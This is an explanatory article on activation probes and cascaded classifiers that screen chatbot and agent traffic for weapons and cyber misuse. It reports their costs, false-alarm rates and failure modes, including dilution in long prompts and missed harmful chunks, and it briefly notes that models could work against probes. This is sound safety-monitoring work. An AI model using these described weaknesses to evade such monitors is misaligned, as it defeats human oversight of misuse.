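Almost all requests to a public chatbot are harmless, so a probe that wrongly flags just 1% of them will raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Companies still use probes on live traffic, mainly because a probe takes so little compute that it can check every request and pass the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier.

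### The cost of checking everything

Having a second language model read every conversation to catch misuse is expensive. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen requests to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to running costs. A probe adds much less because it reuses the model's hidden states, and their illustrative figure is 0.1%.

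A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, a probe on every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare this with a separate 4-billion-parameter model, which needs about 8 billion operations per token, or over 20,000 times as many.

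### Why a high AUROC isn't enough

Llorente-Saguer also tested ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google that reads text rather than hidden states. Its AUROC was 0.94, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless requests it caught only 30% of harmful ones. Llama Guard 3, a similar classifier from Meta, had an AUROC of 0.99 and caught 93%.

AUROC doesn't show this difference because it equals the average share of harmful requests caught over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, and rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range. A detector that caught no harmful requests at false-alarm rates below 1%, and all of them at higher rates, would have an AUROC of 0.99 but be useless to a company that needs a rate below 1%.

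How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how rare harmful requests are. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, T the share of harmful requests that the detector catches, and F the share of harmless ones that it flags:

share of alarms that are right = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. A detector that performs like ShieldGemma catches 30 of them and flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999, so about 0.3% of the requests it flags are harmful. Catching 93 harmful requests instead of 30 would raise that share to 0.9%, while still catching 30 but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 23%.

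A false-alarm rate also applies only to the kind of traffic it was measured on. As the matched pairs showed, a threshold that works for ordinary requests can block most legitimate requests about sensitive material.

### Adding a second check

Suppose a second classifier reads only the requests that the first one flags, and confirms 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. The first detector no longer blocks anything by itself, so the company can also lower its threshold. In the last row below, the first stage catches 80 harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones:

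| Set-up | Harmful requests flagged (of 100) | Harmless requests flagged (of 999,900) | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector only | 30 | 9,999 | 0.3% |
| With a second check | 27 | 100 | 21% |
| With a second check and a lower first threshold | 72 | 500 | 13% |

In the last set-up, the second classifier reads about 5% of the traffic. It can't catch the 20 harmful requests that the first stage missed, because it never receives them.

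The calculation also assumes that the two stages make different mistakes. The harmless requests that reach the second classifier are those the first one flagged, so they may be unusually hard to classify. If the second classifier wrongly flagged 10% of them instead of 1%, the share of alarms that are correct in the second row would fall from 21% to under 3%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report figures for a system of this kind on real traffic. It looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they ran it alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. A linear probe checked every exchange and sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score combined both results:

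final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

The system flagged 0.05% of the traffic, or 500 exchanges per million. That is about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe had forwarded. Nobody knows how many of the flags were correct, but if 100 exchanges per million were harmful, at most a fifth of the flags could have been correct.

The compute such a system needs is roughly the probe's compute plus the second classifier's compute times the share of traffic passed on to it. The illustrative figures from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give 0.1% + 0.055 × 25%, or about 1.5%. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1%. Two earlier versions without a probe flagged slightly less traffic (0.036% and 0.038%) but needed about 8 and 40 times as much compute.

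Some evidence suggests that the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges in which testers tried to get harmful information, the Haiku classifier's scores agreed less with the probe's than with a second text classifier's. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's also caught more harmful exchanges than using either alone. But these were all attempts at misuse, so the comparison doesn't directly show how well the second stage removes false alarms on innocent requests.

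### Long inputs to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts up to about a million tokens. The researchers trained most of the probes on about 3,200 examples, none of them long, but also tested them on prompts close to that limit. These long prompts consisted mostly of code, and some also contained a harmful request.

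The probes differ mainly in how they combine information from separate tokens:

| Design | How it combines tokens | Long harmful prompts missed (%) | Long harmless prompts flagged (%) | Weighted error, all tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | Averages all the scores | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Linear, moving average | Takes the highest value of a running average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 8.63 |
| Attention | Averages all the scores with learned weights | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
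| MultiMax | Adds up the highest scores from several scoring rules | 0.4 | 7.8 | 5.35 |
| Rolling attention | Takes the highest weighted average over any 10 neighbouring tokens | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | As for attention | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | Reads the text | 6.1 | 0.7 | 2.04 |

The last four probes in the table first pass each hidden state through a small non-linear network, so they aren't linear probes.

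A plain average of token scores fails on long prompts because a few high-scoring tokens barely change it. If 50 tokens score +10 and the other 899,950 score −1, the average is −0.9994, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The attention probe can give important tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of small weights can still outweigh a few large ones. In Kramár and colleagues' main results, this probe flagged no harmless long prompts and missed 88% of the harmful ones, which contradicts their statement that it raises too many alarms on long inputs.

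The moving-average probe has the same kind of training as the mean probe and differs only in how it combines the scores. At each token, it updates a running average,

mₜ = 0.5sₜ + 0.5mₜ₋₁

where sₜ is the current token's score, and it reports the highest m in the prompt. This cut the share of long harmful prompts missed from 99.1% to 1.7%. The hidden states therefore did contain the evidence, and averaging had buried it.

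Taking the highest value creates the opposite problem, because a long prompt has more chances of a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, the chance of a false alarm would be 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt. Rolling attention reduces this risk by averaging over ten neighbouring tokens, so a single odd score counts for less.

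Training the attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues therefore selected rolling attention for further tests. They also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The best design resembled MultiMax and had a weighted error of 2.53%, which is not reliably different from rolling attention's.

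The table may understate how well linear probes can perform. On 12 public datasets, the researchers' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work. They attribute the gap to training settings they had chosen for larger probes. Better training would probably help the linear probe on short prompts, but averaging would still dilute a short request in a long prompt.

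The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, so an error of 2.64% doesn't mean that the probe catches 97% of attacks. The selected probe missed 8.6% of short harmful prompts and 26% of harmful multi-turn conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of the prompts and 14% of the conversations, and cost more than 10,000 times as much.

Kramár and colleagues then combined the selected probe with Flash, using two thresholds. The probe classifies a prompt as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if its score is above the upper one. Flash classifies the rest. The most obvious harmful requests therefore never go to Flash, whereas in Anthropic's system they do go to the second classifier. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A combination that cost about a fiftieth as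 much as running Flash on every prompt also had a lower error than Flash alone, although the error bars overlap.

Google has since drawn on these results to put probes for cyber misuse into the public versions of Gemini. People or models working against a probe can make it less reliable.

### Which part of a conversation is harmful?

A model working as an agent may run commands for hours, and one harmful step can occur among many harmless ones. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, built for such sessions at the AI company Reflection AI. The probe reads the activations of Beam, the company's 501-billion-parameter model.

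They trained it on about 52,000 conversations, some from real use and some generated or bought. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. A model judge then labelled each chunk by answering a fixed series of questions about the company's cyber policy, using only the conversation up to that point. If the answer to a question was unclear, the judge explored more than one answer and labelled the chunk only if they all led to the same verdict. This produced just over a million labelled chunks, about 234,000 of them harmful.

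The probe scores every token of the user's requests and the model's output. It compresses the hidden state at one layer from 5,120 numbers to 64, then uses these to update a memory of 128 numbers that carries information forward from earlier tokens. A linear readout turns the memory into a score, but the probe as a whole is not linear. It is small, with about 350,000 weights.

A chunk's label doesn't specify which of its tokens are harmful. In training, the error at each token therefore gets a weight

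αₜ = exp(sₜ/η) / Σ exp(sᵢ/η)

where s is the token's score before the sigmoid, the sum runs over the chunk, and η is 0.1. A token that scores 0.5 higher than another gets e⁵, or about 148, times its weight. In a harmful chunk, the probe then needs a high score only somewhere. In a harmless one, training pushes down the highest scores, which are the likeliest to cause a false alarm.

Alfano and colleagues tested whether the chunk labels helped by training otherwise identical probes with one label per conversation. They measured the area under the ROC curve only for false-alarm rates up to 10%, rescaled so that chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The probes trained on chunk labels were much better at finding harmful requests, scoring 0.900 against 0.641. The probes trained on conversation labels were slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, scoring 0.958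 against 0.947.

They then compared the probe with Kimi K3, a large language model that read each chunk and its context. They set the thresholds to flag at most 5% or 1% of harmless conversations in a validation set, and applied them to new conversations:

| Detector and setting | Harmful chunks caught (%) | Harmful conversations caught (%) | Harmless conversations flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
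| Iris, 5% | 93.1 | 94.1 | 5.44 |
| Kimi K3, 5% | 72.7 | 92.6 | 5.85 |
| Iris, 1% | 65.0 | 80.2 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K3, 1% | 27.7 | 64.9 | 1.22 |

At the 5% setting, the probe and Kimi K3 catch nearly the same share of harmful conversations, so the probe's advantage is mostly in locating the harm. The comparison favours the probe because the same judge labelled its training data and the test data, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written version of the policy.

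The stricter setting is closer to what live traffic requires, but at that setting the probe misses more than a third of harmful chunks. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, about 0.8% of those it flagged would actually be harmful. The probe may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic. At the same setting, it flagged three of 3,217 harmless coding sessions (0.09%) in a separate collection. With that false-alarm rate, about 8% of flagged conversations would be harmful, but this is a rough estimate because it rests on only three sessions.

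With 64 people using Beam at once on four processors, a probe that shared one of the processors reduced the text generated per second by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor cut the loss in output to 0.6%, but output per processor fell by about 20%.

The probe did almost as well when the results of the agent's commands in its training conversations were invented by a language model as when they were real. But a probe trained only on generated conversations did much worse on other sources. On the same rescaled measure, it scored 0.937 on new generated conversations and 0.698 on conversations from real use and outside suppliers. Including those sources in training raised the score on them to 0.836.

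On single requests outside agent sessions, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates. Alfano and colleagues also say that the probe works only with Beam's hidden states and one fixed policy. Other kinds of harm would need their own policies, training data and tests, and whether the approach would work on other deployed systems is still unknown.
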